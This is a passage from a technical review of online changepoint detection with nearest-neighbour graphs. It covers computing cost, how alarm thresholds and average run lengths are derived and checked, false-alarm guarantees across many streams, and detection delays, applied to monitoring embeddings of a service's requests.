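One change can keep the statistic above the threshold for many observations, so Chen ignored any alarm if the statistic had already exceeded the threshold in the previous five days. With a distance that counted the differing entries in two days' networks, three alarms remained: 23 September, 2 January and 2 February. Chen matched them to the start and end of the autumn term and the start of the spring term, but used the university's 2015–16 calendar because the original was unavailable. A second distance, which adjusted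 for the number of calls, gave six alarms. The target ARL was 10,000 observations, or about 27 years at one observation a day.

### Computing cost and software

The main computation in the window rule is calculating distances. With embeddings of 768 numbers, each squared distance takes about 2,300 additions, subtractions and multiplications, and each new observation requires 199 distances when L = 200. That makes about 460,000 operations per request, or 5.3 million a second at a million requests a day. A processor core that performs a billion operations a second would spend about 0.5% of its time on this. Producing the embedding takes far more computation, since a model with 100 million parameters needs roughly 200 million operations for every token it processes.

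The remaining steps take even less computation. An observation has k others pointing to it on average, so with k = 5, about five observations need a replacement neighbour when the oldest one leaves. The program can find the replacements from stored distances. Moving the split by one position changes the label of one observation, so the program only has to recount the edges attached to it. The graph's mutual-neighbour average and in-degree variance are the same for every split. The embeddings in the window take about 0.6 megabytes.

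T₁ and T₂ need more computation and memory as the stream gets longer. After one day, each new request would need a million distances, or 2.3 billion operations, and the stored embeddings would take up 3 gigabytes. T₁ would also have to check about a million splits. *A grid-based methodology for fast online changepoint detection* (2025) tests only the candidate change times on a moving grid, which would reduce the number of splits but not the number of distances.

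Kernel methods, which compare samples by their average pairwise similarities, can retain information from old data with less memory and computation. The algorithm in *Optimal Online Change Detection via Random Fourier Features* (2025) converts each observation into a vector of random features and stores sums of these vectors. Its time per observation and total memory grow with the logarithm of the number of observations, and it discards data only after an alarm. Such sums are not enough to build a nearest-neighbour graph, which requires the individual observations.

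Approximate neighbour search is another way to save time. Liu and Chen (2020), in *A Fast and Efficient Change-point Detection Framework based on Approximate k-Nearest Neighbor*, used a kd-tree, which repeatedly divides the observations by the value of one coordinate and then searches only nearby regions. Their method is offline: it builds one graph for a complete sequence of n observations. They put its running time at the order of

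dn(log n + k log d) + nk²,

where d is the dimension. This is nearly proportional to n, but their measurements grew much faster. With 500 dimensions, the analysis took 0.8 seconds for 1,000 observations and 726 seconds for 30,000. That is about 900 times as long for 30 times as much data, which is what one would expect from comparing every pair. A likely explanation is that a tree over 1,000 points uses only about ten successive divisions, so it ignores most of the 500 coordinates and rules out few points. The method was still more than six times as fast as the older spanning-tree version at both lengths.

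For a window of 200, exact search takes so little computation that there is little reason to approximate. Even with L = 10,000, exact updates would need about 270 million operations a second. By contrast, rerunning Liu and Chen's analysis at that length took 76 seconds, during which about 880 more requests would arrive. An operator who uses an approximate index on a stream should check that its accuracy does not depend on the order in which observations arrive. If the index finds recent neighbours more reliably than old ones, recent observations will seem to cluster together even when nothing has changed.

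The R package gStream (Chen and Chu, 2019, *Graph-Based Sequential Change-Point Detection for Streaming Data*) implements the window rule for Z, W, S and M. Its main function takes a complete matrix of distances, so it replays a stored sequence, and an operator would need separate code to process observations as they arrive. For a day's requests, the matrix would have a trillion entries and take up 8 terabytes. The default n0 is 0.3L, or 60 observations for L = 200, although the manual recommends 0.2L. A May 2026 build of the package was still version 0.2.0.

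A newer graph method, from *High-Dimensional Change Point Detection via Graph Spanning Ratios* (Papagiannouli, Sun and Spokoiny, 2025), does process a stream as it arrives. It adds up the squared lengths of a graph's edges instead of counting them, and compares the total for the whole window with the totals for separate graphs on its older and newer parts. The simpler version always cuts the window in the middle. When the method was applied to daily returns of S&P 500 companies, each half of the window had 32 observations, so the middle cut would line up with a change only after 32 trading days, or about six weeks. Another version tries every cut and can react sooner, but it needs two new graphs for each cut, whereas the nearest-neighbour test keeps one graph and changes only the labels.

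Papagiannouli and colleagues set their thresholds by resampling a training sample that contains no change and recording the largest value of the statistic in each resampled sequence. This controls the chance of a false alarm over a stretch as long as the training sample but does not directly set the ARL.

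## How is the alarm threshold chosen?

An operator who wants an average run length (ARL) of 10,000 observations has to find the threshold b that produces it. The cut-offs for a single two-sample test are far too low. A one-sided 5% test compares Z with 1.64, while a monitor with a window of 200 needs a threshold between about 3.7 and 4.2.

### Why scanning needs its own threshold

With L = 200 and n0 = 3, each new observation leads to 195 comparisons, one for each allowed split, or nearly two million over 10,000 observations. If these comparisons were independent, the operator would need a threshold of about 4.9 to expect only one false alarm. But neighbouring splits differ in the label of a single observation, and successive windows share 199 of their 200 observations, so the comparisons largely repeat one another and a lower threshold is enough.

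In the simulation described earlier, ignoring the search over splits raised the false-alarm rate from about 5% to between 30% and 51%. To correct this, Song ran the full search on 10,000 sequences that contained no change and set each threshold so that only 5% of the maxima exceeded it. On new sequences, the false-alarm rate was between 4.1% and 6.1%.

A live monitor searches over time as well as over splits, so its threshold has to account for both. Song could simulate because the distribution of the data was known, but an operator cannot do this without knowing F₀. Chen also rejects resampling the historical data, because a limited history may not represent the stream well and resampling would take too long online. Chen instead gives a formula for the ARL at any threshold b, so the operator can choose a target ARL and solve for b.

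### From edge counts to a Gaussian surface

The derivation treats Z as the height of a random surface whose horizontal axes are the current time n and the split t. A false alarm occurs when the surface rises above b at any allowed split.

For a long window, this surface behaves like a Gaussian random field, meaning that its heights at any finite set of points are jointly normal. The proof is not routine because the graph's edges all depend on one another. Each observation has exactly k outgoing edges, so the absence of one edge makes others more likely.

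Chen avoids this problem by first replacing the edges with random indicators that have the same rates of mutual and shared neighbours but are otherwise independent. Each indicator depends on only a few others, and Chen uses Stein's method, which bounds how far a sum's distribution is from normal, to show that their sums become normal as L grows. Chen then restores the requirement that every observation has k outgoing edges, which recovers the original graph, and the limit is still normal. The argument assumes that in-degrees stay bounded and that observations are independent over time.

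The approximation is least accurate for splits near the ends of the window, where one group is very small. These splits also allow the fastest alarms.

### How quickly the surface changes

A false alarm is more likely when the surface changes quickly, because neighbouring heights are less alike and the search amounts to more separate tests. Two slopes, g₁(u) and g₂(u), measure how quickly it changes, where u = (n − t)/L is the newer group's share of the window. If the split moves by a small fraction δ of the window, the correlation between the old and new heights is about 1 − g₁(u)δ. If the current time moves by the same amount and the split stays where it is, the correlation is about 1 − g₂(u)δ.

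Both slopes depend on the quantities that determine the variance of the crossing count, namely the average number of mutual neighbours m and the in-degree variance v. With h = 4u(1 − u), Chen's first slope is

g₁(u) = [4h(k + m) + 2(1 − h)v] / {h[h(k + m) + (1 − h)v]}.

At the middle split, h is 1 and g₁ is 4. Moving the split by one observation in a window of 200 therefore lowers the correlation by 4/200, or 2%. When the newer group has three observations, the slope is about 37 (for k = 1, m = 0.5 and v = 1), and the same move lowers the correlation by about 18%.

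The second slope is more complicated because the graph itself changes as observations enter and leave the window:

g₂(u) = {h²[m + v + 2k² − k + 2mₖ − 2qₖ] + h[2qₖ − 3v − 2k² + 4k] + 2v} / {h[h(k + m) + (1 − h)v]}.

The two new quantities, mₖ and qₖ, concern each observation's kth neighbour, which is the furthest one it points to and the first that a closer arrival displaces. Here mₖ is the average number of kth neighbours that point back, and qₖ is the average number of other observations that point to the same kth neighbour.

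### The formula for the average run length

The last step uses a result that Siegmund and Venkatraman proved in 1995 about how often such a surface crosses a high level. Crossings come in clusters, because a surface that is above b at one point is often above it nearby. When b is high, separate clusters are rare and nearly independent, so the time to the first one approximately follows an exponential distribution. For a finite window, Chen's approximation to its mean is

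E∞(T) ≈ L√(2π) exp(b²/2) / (b³ I),

where

I = ∫ g₁(u) g₂(u) r(b√(2g₁(u)/L)) r(b√(2g₂(u)/L)) du,

and the integral runs from n0/L to n1/L.

The factor √(2π) exp(b²/2) is one divided by the standard normal density at b, and is the main reason the ARL grows quickly with the threshold. The b³ in the denominator partly offsets this growth. It combines two effects. The chance that a normal variable exceeds b is roughly its density divided by b, which contributes a factor of 1/b. Peaks also become narrower as b rises, so the number of effectively separate tests grows like b² along each of the two axes, which contributes a factor of b⁴.

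The function r allows for the fact that the monitor sees the surface only at whole observations and can miss a peak between them. Chen uses the approximation

r(x) ≈ [Φ(y) − 1/2] / [y²Φ(y) + yφ(y)], with y = x/2.

Here Φ(y) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below y, and φ(y) is the standard normal density at y. The value of r is close to 1 for small x and falls as x increases.

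For example, when L = 200, n0 = 3, n1 = 197, k = 1, m = 0.5, v = 1 and b = 4.38, exp(b²/2) is about 14,650 and numerical integration gives I ≈ 9.2, so the ARL is about 9,500. Chen's calculation for independent normal data in 1,000 dimensions gives the same threshold, 4.38, for a target ARL of 10,000.

The operator chooses L, k, n0 and n1, and estimates m, v, mₖ and qₖ from the historical sample. Chen suggests updating these estimates with new observations as long as there is no alarm. This makes them more precise, though an undetected change would also affect them.

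The estimates come from the graph, so the threshold depends on the distance as well as the window. In Chen's phone-call example, two distances gave thresholds of 3.92 and 3.98 for the same target ARL, after the skewness correction described next.

### Why the plain formula is usually too cautious for Z

Chen compared the formula's thresholds with those from 10,000 simulated runs on independent normal data. The results below are for a target ARL of 10,000, with k = 5 and n0 = 3.

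| Window | Dimensions | Simulated threshold | Plain formula | With skewness correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 10 | 4.16 | 4.31 | 4.18 |
| 200 | 100 | 3.79 | 4.31 | 3.81 |
| 200 | 1,000 | 3.75 | 4.32 | 3.72 |
| 200 | 10,000 | 3.68 | 4.32 | 3.69 |
| 50 | 10 | 4.57 | 4.28 | 4.50 |
| 50 | 100 | 3.95 | 4.29 | 4.09 |
| 50 | 1,000 | 3.95 | 4.29 | 3.97 |
| 50 | 10,000 | 3.91 | 4.29 | 3.92 |

The plain formula gives nearly the same threshold in every dimension, although the correct threshold falls considerably as the dimension rises. In 1,000 dimensions with L = 200, the formula's threshold is too high by 0.57. If the ARL grows with the threshold at the rate the formula implies, this error makes the ARL roughly eight times as long as the operator asked for. The detector then raises fewer false alarms but takes longer to detect real changes.

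The plain threshold can also be too low. With 10 dimensions and a window of 50, it is 0.29 too low, which cuts the ARL to roughly a third of its target.

Z is usually left-skewed near the ends of the window. It has a ceiling because the crossing count cannot fall below zero. In the example with k = 1, Z cannot exceed about 3.4 when the newer group has three observations, or about 4.3 when it has five, even if no edges cross. The lower limit is further away, because many edges cross at once if one of the few newer observations is a hub.

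The plain formula assumes Z is normal at these splits, so it counts crossings that cannot happen. In the example, splits within 20 observations of either end make up 18% of the candidates but contribute nearly half of I. For the same reason, the smallest groups almost never caused false alarms in Chen's simulations, so the simulated thresholds for L = 200 were the same to two decimal places with n0 = 3 and n0 = 10.

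### The skewness correction

The correction adjusts for the shape of Z's distribution separately at each split. Let γ be the skewness of Z at a given split, which is the average of Z³ when nothing has changed. Chen multiplies the integrand of I by

c(u) = exp[(b − θ)²/2 + γθ³/6] / √(1 + γθ), where θ = [√(1 + 2γb) − 1]/γ.

This factor is an approximate density for a variable with skewness γ divided by the standard normal density, both evaluated at b. It equals 1 when γ is 0. If γ = −0.05 and b = 3.75, it is 0.67, so crossings at that split are a third less frequent than the plain formula implies.

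Besides mutual and shared neighbours, γ depends on how often five patterns of three edges occur in the graph, such as three observations that all point to the same fourth one. The operator estimates these rates from the historical sample too.

The corrected thresholds are much closer to the simulated ones. For L = 200, the largest error across Chen's settings was 0.04, which changes the ARL by roughly 15%. For L = 50, it was 0.14, which makes the ARL more than 50% longer than intended.

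The correction does not work at every split, however. If γ is below −1/(2b), the expression under the square root in θ is negative and θ does not exist. At b = 3.75 the limit is −0.13, and γ can easily fall below that at splits near the ends of the window. For such splits, Chen and Zhang, who developed the correction for offline use, extrapolate θ from splits where it exists. They call this a heuristic, so the good agreement in the table rests partly on simulation, not only on the derivation.

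### Thresholds for W, S and M

Chu and Chen derived formulas of the same kind for the newer statistics. The one for W has the same form as the one for Z, with different slopes. D also has a similar formula, with twice the rate of false alarms because D can cross in either direction. (Their theorem gives the first slope as 1/(2u(1 − u)) for W and 1/(u(1 − u)) for D. The two appear to be swapped. W equals Z at the middle split, where Chen's g₁ is 4, and the printed formula for W gives 2.)

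For M, false alarms from W and D simply add up, because the two are independent in the limit:

1/ARL(M) ≈ 1/ARL(W) + 1/ARL(D).

If W and D each have an ARL of 20,000 at the chosen threshold, M has an ARL of 10,000. S is a sum of squares, so it needs a separate formula, in which the ARL grows like exp(b/2)/b².

To check these formulas, Chu and Chen set thresholds for an ARL of 2,000 and measured the actual ARL in 1,000 simulated runs. They used L = 200 and k = 5, with n0 = 35 or 40, and three kinds of independent data: normal in 10 dimensions, t-distributed (heavy-tailed) in 100, and log-normal in 1,000. The table gives the range over the six combinations of n0 and data type.

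| Statistic | Actual ARL, plain formula | Actual ARL, with skewness correction |
|---|---|---|
| W | 1,082 to 1,680 | 1,904 to 2,363 |
| M | 1,050 to 1,634 | 1,860 to 2,110 |
| S | 1,855 to 2,517 | No correction available |

With 1,000 runs, each measured ARL has a standard error of about 3%, so most of the remaining errors for M could be due to chance.

The plain formula sets the threshold too low for W and M, which is the more troublesome error because false alarms then occur up to almost twice as often as intended. A low threshold also makes a monitor look better than it is. On the 10-dimensional data, W detected 21% of changes within 50 observations with the plain threshold, but only 13% with either the corrected or the simulated one.

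W has a long upper tail because a few chance edges inside a small group can raise it sharply. With k = 5, a newer group of three has an expected 0.15 internal edges. If two of the three are mutual neighbours, the group has two internal edges and W jumps to about 4. With an average of two mutual neighbours per observation, this happens about 3% of the time when nothing has changed, so a monitor with n0 = 3 would frequently raise false alarms. A newer group of 35 has about 30 expected internal edges, so one more makes little difference.

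These checks used a large n0, so they support the corrected thresholds for W and M only if the operator waits for at least 35 observations after a change. In their own analysis of New York taxi trips, Chu and Chen used a smaller n0 relative to the window, with n0 = 5 for a window of 30 and n0 = 8 for a window of 50. Their accuracy tables do not cover those settings.

S has no skewness correction because the corrected integrand can easily become infinite, and the result would depend heavily on extrapolation. An earlier offline paper by the same two authors, *Asymptotic Distribution-Free Change-Point Detection for Multivariate and non-Euclidean Data* (2017), also omits the correction. Chu and Chen therefore recommend M for detecting general changes. However, the uncorrected formula for S was at worst 7% below the target ARL and 26% above it, which weakens the case against S. An operator who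 wants a smaller n0 can still adjust that formula only by simulation.

### One false alarm a month

If each request counts as one observation, an operator with a million requests a day needs an average run length (ARL) of 30 million observations to limit false alarms to one a month.

Because the ARL grows quickly with b, the threshold does not have to rise much. With the values from the earlier example, the plain formula gives b ≈ 6.0 for n0 = 3 and b ≈ 5.8 for n0 = 60. The estimate is about 5.6 if the operator starts from Chen's corrected threshold of 3.72 for an ARL of 10,000 and assumes that skewness reduces the false alarm rate by the same factor at every threshold. A reasonable range is therefore 5.5 to 6.

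The higher threshold slows detection even when the change is obvious. In the example with k = 1, if the old and new observations separate perfectly, Z can pass 3.73 after four new observations but can't pass 6 until there are eleven.

The larger difficulty is that nobody has checked the formulas at an ARL as high as the 30 million target. Chen's comparison stops at 10,000 and Chu and Chen's at 2,000, so the target is 3,000 times the first and 15,000 times the second.

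Errors in the threshold matter more when the threshold is high. An error of 0.1 changes the ARL by about 40% near b = 3.75 and by about 80% near b = 6. Raising the threshold from 5.6 to 6.0 increases the ARL about ninefold.

Skewness also has a larger effect at higher thresholds. The window still holds only 200 observations, so the statistic's distribution is no closer to normal, but the alarm depends on a more extreme part of its tail. By Chen's correction factor, a skewness of +0.1 makes false alarms 1.7 times as frequent as the plain formula predicts when b = 3.75, and 10.6 times as frequent when b = 6. A skewness of −0.05 makes them two-thirds as frequent as predicted when b = 3.75, and just over one-ninth as frequent when b = 6.

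At b = 6, the correction for this fails for any skewness below −0.08, so more of the window depends on extrapolation. An operator who uses W without the correction could get several false alarms a month instead of one. An operator who uses Z in high dimensions would probably get fewer false alarms than intended and detect changes more slowly.

Batching avoids most of this problem. With 1,000 batches a day, one false alarm a month means an ARL of 30,000, only three times the longest ARL Chen checked. Scaling up from 3.72 in the same way gives a threshold of about 4.05.

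Another option is to measure the ARL by simulation. *gridcp* (2026) describes a Python package for online change detection that generates no-change streams, each as long as the target ARL, and picks the threshold that about 37% (1/e) of them never exceed. If the time to a false alarm is exponentially distributed, this threshold gives the target ARL. One example used 20,000 streams, which would require 600 billion observations for an ARL of 30 million.

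A rougher estimate of the ARL, to within about 10%, takes far less computation. It requires around 100 false alarms, which take three billion observations to collect. At the 460,000 operations per observation estimated earlier, a core that performs a billion operations a second would need 16 days, and a hundred such cores would need about four hours.

The operator could create the no-change streams by shuffling the embeddings stored in its archive. Chen's objection that historical data are too limited is weaker for a service that collects a million observations a day. However, shuffling removes any dependence between successive requests, so the result would hold only for a stream without such dependence.

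A monitor can also use a threshold that guarantees a minimum ARL without approximating the tail. One example comes from Stamtelis and Koutsopoulos (2026), in *Sequential Testing on Complex and High Dimensional Data Streams*, who track the prediction errors of a model trained on data from before any change. They limit each error to the range from −C to C, add up how far the squared deviations exceed their normal level, and subtract a small allowance c at each step. The alarm goes off when the running total, which they reset to zero whenever it would become negative, reaches

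2C⁴ ln(ARL)/c.

If the errors are independent and identically distributed, with a known mean and variance, the true ARL is at least the target. Raising the target from 10,000 to 30 million multiplies this threshold by 1.9. The guarantee covers the worst possible spread of errors within the range, so the true ARL may be much longer than the target, and detection slower than necessary. Chen's formula is meant to make the ARL equal the target, but the true ARL could fall below it if the approximation is wrong.

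## What does an average run length guarantee?

If a monitor meets its average run length (ARL) target exactly, the operator knows how long it will run, on average, before its first false alarm. The engineer on call may care more about the chance of a false alarm on a given night, and whoever investigates the alarms will want to know what share of them are false. The ARL gives that chance only under an extra assumption, and that share only if the operator also knows how often real changes occur.

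### Three limits on false alarms

Let T be the time of the first alarm on a stream in which nothing ever changes. Song lists three common requirements.

| Requirement | Formula |
|---|---|
| Minimum ARL | E∞(T) ≥ γ |
| Horizon limit: a bounded chance of a false alarm by time H | P∞(T ≤ H) ≤ α |
| Lifetime limit: a bounded chance of ever raising a false alarm | P∞(T < ∞) ≤ α |

The lifetime limit is the strictest. It requires that, with probability at least 1 − α, the alarm never goes off. For any α below 1, the mean of T is therefore infinite, so the rule meets every ARL target. It also meets every horizon limit with the same α. However, according to *Non-partitioned e-detectors for nonparametric sequential change detection* (2026), rules that limit the probability of a false alarm often take longer to detect a change.

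A horizon limit also implies a minimum ARL. Since T is at least H + 1 with probability at least 1 − α, its mean is at least (1 − α)(H + 1). A 5% limit over 10,000 observations gives an ARL of at least 9,500, but it does not bound the chance of a false alarm after that.

A minimum ARL implies neither of the other two. A sequence of independent tests that each raise a false alarm with probability 1/10,000 has an ARL of 10,000, but is certain to raise one eventually. A rule that raises a false alarm at the first observation with probability one half, and otherwise at observation 19,999, has the same ARL.

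Making false alarms more likely at the start of monitoring, and slightly less likely afterwards, can help a rule detect shifts that are already present without changing its ARL. *Universality of e-detectors for ARL control* (Ramdas, 2026) compares two rules for normally distributed data, both with an ARL of 100. The steady rule has a 1% chance of a false alarm at every observation. The fast-start rule has a 10% chance at the first observation and about 0.9% at each one after that. If the mean has already risen by one standard deviation when monitoring begins, the fast-start rule detects this at the first observation 39% of the time, compared with 9% for the steady rule. It detects later changes a little more slowly, taking 11.5 observations on average instead of 10.8. An ARL of 100 therefore doesn't rule out a 10% chance of an immediate false alarm, which an operator would face each time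 they restarted the fast-start monitor after a deployment.

To rule this out, *A complete characterization of sequential testability and change detectability in i.i.d. models* (2026) adds to the ARL requirement limits on the chance of a false alarm by fixed times. If the limit at time t is t/γ, a rule with γ = 10,000 has at most a 10% chance of a false alarm in its first 1,000 observations.

### From a mean to a probability

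The threshold formulas of Chen and Chu and Chen treat the run length as approximately exponential, so after a long quiet period the chance of a false alarm in the next hour is about the same as it was at the start. This gives

P∞(T ≤ H) ≈ 1 − exp(−H/ARL).

With an ARL of 10,000, the chance of a false alarm is about 9.5% by step 1,000 and 63% by step 10,000. Half of first false alarms come before about step 6,900.

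The formula also gives the ARL needed for a chosen false-alarm probability. For a 5% chance of a false alarm by time H, the ARL has to be 19.5 times H. An operator who receives 1,000 batches a day and wants at most a 5% chance of a false alarm in a year needs an ARL of about 7.1 million batches. In Chen's comparison of detection power, the change came 200 observations after monitoring began, and the chance of stopping before the change was fixed at 1%. If run lengths are exponential, that corresponds to an ARL of about 19,900 observations.

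When the exponential approximation holds, the ARL determines the probability of a false alarm by any given time, which is why *Asymptotic Exponentiality of the Distribution of First Exit Times* calls it an "exhaustive performance metric". But the accuracy tables for the nearest-neighbour rules cover only the mean, so the exponential shape is supported only by theory for long windows.

Comparing the alarm rate implied by an ARL with the observed rate can reveal a problem. *A Method for Detecting Life-Threatening Signals in Serum Potassium Level* (2016) describes monitoring patients after heart attacks with a rule whose ARL was about 180 measurements. If nothing changed, 28% of patients should have had an alarm within 60 measurements, but 39% of survivors did. With a higher threshold and an ARL of about 1,200, the expected figure was 5%, but 23% of survivors had an alarm. The paper concludes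 that potassium levels change in survivors too. Dependence between a patient's successive measurements could also have produced extra alarms, and we cannot separate the two explanations from the counts alone.

A cruder bound does not need the exponential approximation. *Statistical process control via p-values* (2026) shows that if the chance of a false alarm at each update is at most a, the chance of one in the first m updates is at most ma, and the ARL is at least 1/(2a) + 1/2. This holds however strongly the updates depend on one another. To use it with a nearest-neighbour monitor, the operator could shuffle the time labels in each window and repeat the search over splits for every shuffle. Setting a to 1/20,000 would guarantee an ARL of at least 10,000 and at most a 5% chance of a false alarm in the first 1,000 updates.

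That takes at least 19,999 shuffles per update. With L = 200 and k = 5, the graph has 1,000 edges, so the program would check about 20 million edge labels per update, which takes far more computation than the distances do. This is practical if the test updates once per batch, but it is a lot of computation to repeat for every request. The bound still requires the observations within each window to be exchangeable.

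### False alarms in a day or a month

The table converts an ARL of 10,000 into calendar time for a service that receives a million requests a day. The conversion assumes that run lengths are exponentially distributed and that the operator restarts the monitor after each alarm.

| One observation | False alarms in 30 days | Chance of at least one in a day | Chance of at least one in a week |
|---|---|---|---|
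| A request | 3,000 | Almost 100% | Almost 100% |
| A minute of traffic | 4.3 | 13% | 64% |
| A batch of 1,000 requests | 3 | 9.5% | 50% |

At a million requests a day, an ARL of 10,000 requests means about 100 false alarms a day, which would make the monitor useless to a human team. With one test a minute, an ARL of 10,000 tests means about one false alarm a week.

The operator should not, however, move from the first row to the second by checking a 200-request window only once a minute. About 694 requests arrive in a minute, so each window would cover the last 17 seconds and the monitor would skip the rest. A change at a random moment would fall inside a window only 29% of the time. The operator should instead summarize each minute's traffic as one observation or use a window longer than a minute.

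### How many of the alarms are false?

Chu and Chen call the ARL "a common way to measure the false discovery rate". Like Chen, who uses a similar phrase, they control the ARL rather than the false discovery rate (FDR) in the usual sense, which is the expected share of declared changes that are false. A procedure with a given ARL can have almost any FDR.

Suppose false alarms occur f times a month, real changes occur c times a month, and the monitor detects a share p of them. In the long run, the share of alarms that are false is

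f/(f + pc).

The ARL fixes only the rate of false alarms, f, not the share of alarms that are false. With one false alarm a week, one real change a month and perfect detection, about four alarms in five are false. If the monitor misses half of the real changes, about nine in ten are false. If the service changes every day and the monitor detects every change, only about one alarm in eight is false.

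To reduce the share of alarms that are false to 10% with one real change a month, the operator could have only one false alarm every nine months. At one test a minute, that requires an ARL of about 390,000. To set such a target, the operator needs an estimate of how often real changes happen, which may not be available for a new service.

### Many streams at once

Operators may want a separate monitor for each customer, language or model version, so that they can tell from an alarm where the change is. If each request is one observation, splitting the traffic does not in itself add false alarms. At an ARL of 10,000, a million requests produce about 100 false alarms whether they form one stream or a hundred. But if every request enters three streams, one for its customer, one for its language and one for its model version, the total rises to about 300.

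A hundred streams, each with one observation a minute and an average run length (ARL) of 10,000 observations, produce about 14 false alarms a day in total. To reduce that to one a week, the operator would have to raise each stream's ARL to about a million.

Dandapanthula and Ramdas (2025), in *Multiple testing in multi-stream sequential change detection*, study this problem for procedures that flag streams as changed. Let N be the number of streams a procedure flags at a given time, and V the number of those that have not changed. The FDR is the expected value of V/N, with V/N set to zero when N is zero. The per-family error rate is the expected value of V.

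Their first result is that no procedure with a finite ARL can keep the FDR below 100% for every rule a user might follow in deciding when to stop. Suppose that no stream ever changes. A procedure with a finite ARL will still eventually name a stream, and if the user stops at that moment, every named stream is wrong. The FDR at that moment is therefore 100%, however large the ARL is.

A method can limit the false discovery rate (FDR) at each fixed time, but this does not protect someone who acts on the first alarm. Dandapanthula and Ramdas simulated 100 independent normal streams for 400 steps and applied an existing method with a 5% FDR limit at each step. When no stream changed, the FDR at steps 100, 200 and 400 was close to 5%. When they stopped each run at its first report, 91% of runs ended in a false report.

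An alternative is to let the permitted error grow with the time spent monitoring. Error over patience is the largest value of the FDR when the user stops, divided by the expected time until then, across all stopping rules with a finite expected duration and all times at which the streams might change. If it is at most α, a user who monitors for B steps on average has an FDR of at most αB. Limiting the FDR to 5% over an average of 400 steps requires α = 0.05/400, which also guarantees an ARL of at least 1/α, or 8,000 steps.

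The e-d-BH procedure achieves this with an e-detector for each stream, which is a running measure of evidence that the stream has changed. While the stream has not changed, the e-detector's expected value is at most the expected time elapsed, under any stopping rule. With K streams, e-d-BH finds the largest r for which at least r streams have evidence of K/(αr) or more, and flags the r streams with the most evidence. Each stream therefore needs less evidence when many change together. A simpler version, e-d-Bonferroni, always uses the threshold K/α and limits the per-family error rate.

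SHEREF, a third option from *Sequential Change Point Detection with FDR Control in Reconfigurable Sensor Networks* (2025), divides each stream's evidence by the time elapsed and limits the FDR at each fixed time. It also allows streams to join and leave, as customers do. Dandapanthula and Ramdas compared all three options with separate charts that ignored the number of streams, again using 100 simulated normal streams.

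| Procedure | Runs with a false report by step 400 when nothing changed | Steps to name 80% of 10 changed streams | Steps to name 80% of 50 changed streams |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate charts, each with an ARL of at least 8,000 | 97% | 61 | 68 |
| e-d-Bonferroni | 3% | 104 | 112 |
| e-d-BH | 3% | 85 | 77 |
| SHEREF | 6% | 77 | 68 |

The 97% roughly matches the exponential formula's prediction, since a hundred streams over 400 steps make 40,000 observations, five times the guaranteed ARL. e-d-BH avoids those false reports but takes 24 extra steps when ten streams change and only 9 when fifty do.

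In these simulations, every procedure in the table received the true size of the shift. The error guarantee holds without that information and even when the streams are dependent, but it covers only one change per stream and only the streams named when the user stops.

An operator can get an ordinary FDR limit at any stopping time by giving up a finite ARL. Dandapanthula and Ramdas show how to do this by giving less weight to later candidate change times. One natural choice of weights divides the initial evidence for a change at step 10,000 by about 100 million. In their simulated setting, making up for this takes roughly 150 extra observations.

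Bayesian methods add a prior for how often streams change, which the ARL leaves out. One such rule in the comparison kept its average FDR below 5% when the simulated changes followed its prior, but when nothing changed, 95% of its runs ended in a false report.

### Can nearest-neighbour alarms feed these procedures?

They cannot do so as they stand, because the statistic Z can be negative and is not on the scale required of an e-detector. The operator could try a cruder measure of evidence that is 0 until the nearest-neighbour alarm goes off and 10,000 afterwards. Ramdas proves that this measure is an e-detector only if the alarm meets a stricter condition than an ARL of 10,000. For any rule for when to stop watching, the chance of a false alarm by then must be at most the expected watching time divided by 10,000.

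The window rule generally fails this condition at the first observation, because the statistic tends to stay above the threshold for several observations at a time. If each such episode lasts five observations on average and episodes start 10,000 observations apart, the statistic is above the threshold at about five in every 10,000 observations. The chance of an alarm at the first observation is therefore about 5/10,000, but the condition allows only 1/10,000. Someone who can see the statistic can violate the condition by a wider margin if they stop at once when it is low and wait when it is just below the threshold. Replacing the 10,000 with a low enough number would make the condition hold, but neither Chen nor Chu and Chen derive a safe value.

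Two workarounds seem possible, though they are inferences from the theory and not tested methods. One is to report at fixed times, for instance once a day. For each stream, the operator takes the highest value z that the statistic reached that day, uses the threshold formula to find the ARL that z would give as a threshold, and computes

p = 1 − exp(−H/ARL(z)),

where H is the number of observations in the day. This is the approximate chance of reaching z that day if nothing changed. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure then finds the largest r for which at least r of the K streams have p ≤ qr/K, and names those r. If the streams are independent and the formula is accurate, the FDR of each daily report is at most q.

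With 100 streams, one observation a minute and q = 5%, a stream that changes alone needs a p of 0.0005 to be reported, which corresponds to an ARL of about 2.9 million. No one has checked the formula at ARLs close to that large. On days when no stream changes, one report in twenty would still list at least one.

The other workaround is to use each observation in only one window and run a permutation test on each new window. If the observations in a window are exchangeable given everything that came before, the chance of a false alarm is at most the test's level whatever happened earlier. This satisfies Ramdas's condition when time is counted in windows, so e-d-BH could then use the alarms. But with L = 200 and batches of 1,000 requests, the test would run only once every 4.8 hours, and it would miss a change that fell exactly between two windows.

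"Everything that came before" includes the other streams, and this requirement is easy to violate. Dandapanthula and Ramdas give the example of two streams in which the second always shows the next value of the first. Prompts and responses come close to this, because a prompt arrives a few seconds before its response and predicts much of its content. An operator who monitors both should add each prompt to its stream only when the response is ready, so that neither stream reveals the other's next value in advance.

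## Which changes are detected, and how fast?

In a simulation, researchers know when the distribution changes, so they can measure how often a monitor detects the change and how quickly. Chu and Chen simulated streams of independent, normally distributed observations in 100 dimensions. The change occurred as soon as monitoring began, after 200 historical observations. In one version, the mean moved by a distance of 2.6, and in the other, the standard deviation also fell by 22% in every direction. They used L = 200, k = 5 and n0 = 25, aimed for an average run length (ARL) of 2,000, and ran 1,000 streams for each version.

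| Statistic | Mean only: caught within 50 | Average delay | Mean and spread: caught within 50 | Average delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Z | 67% | 44 | 48% | 50 |
| W | 91% | 32 | 98% | 23 |
| S | 86% | 35 | 98% | 24 |
| M | 89% | 33 | 98% | 24 |

The distributions differ more in the second version, and W, S and M detected that change sooner. Z took longer because it detects changes in spread poorly. Within 30 observations, W detected 85% of these changes and Z only 6%. If each observation were a batch of 1,000 requests, at a million requests a day, a delay of 23 would be 33 minutes and a delay of 50 would be 72 minutes. However, an ARL of 2,000 batches allows a false alarm every two days, and a stricter target would lengthen all of these delays.

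W did very well on the second version even though it mainly responds to shifts in the mean, probably because the same shift is easier to detect when the new observations are less scattered.

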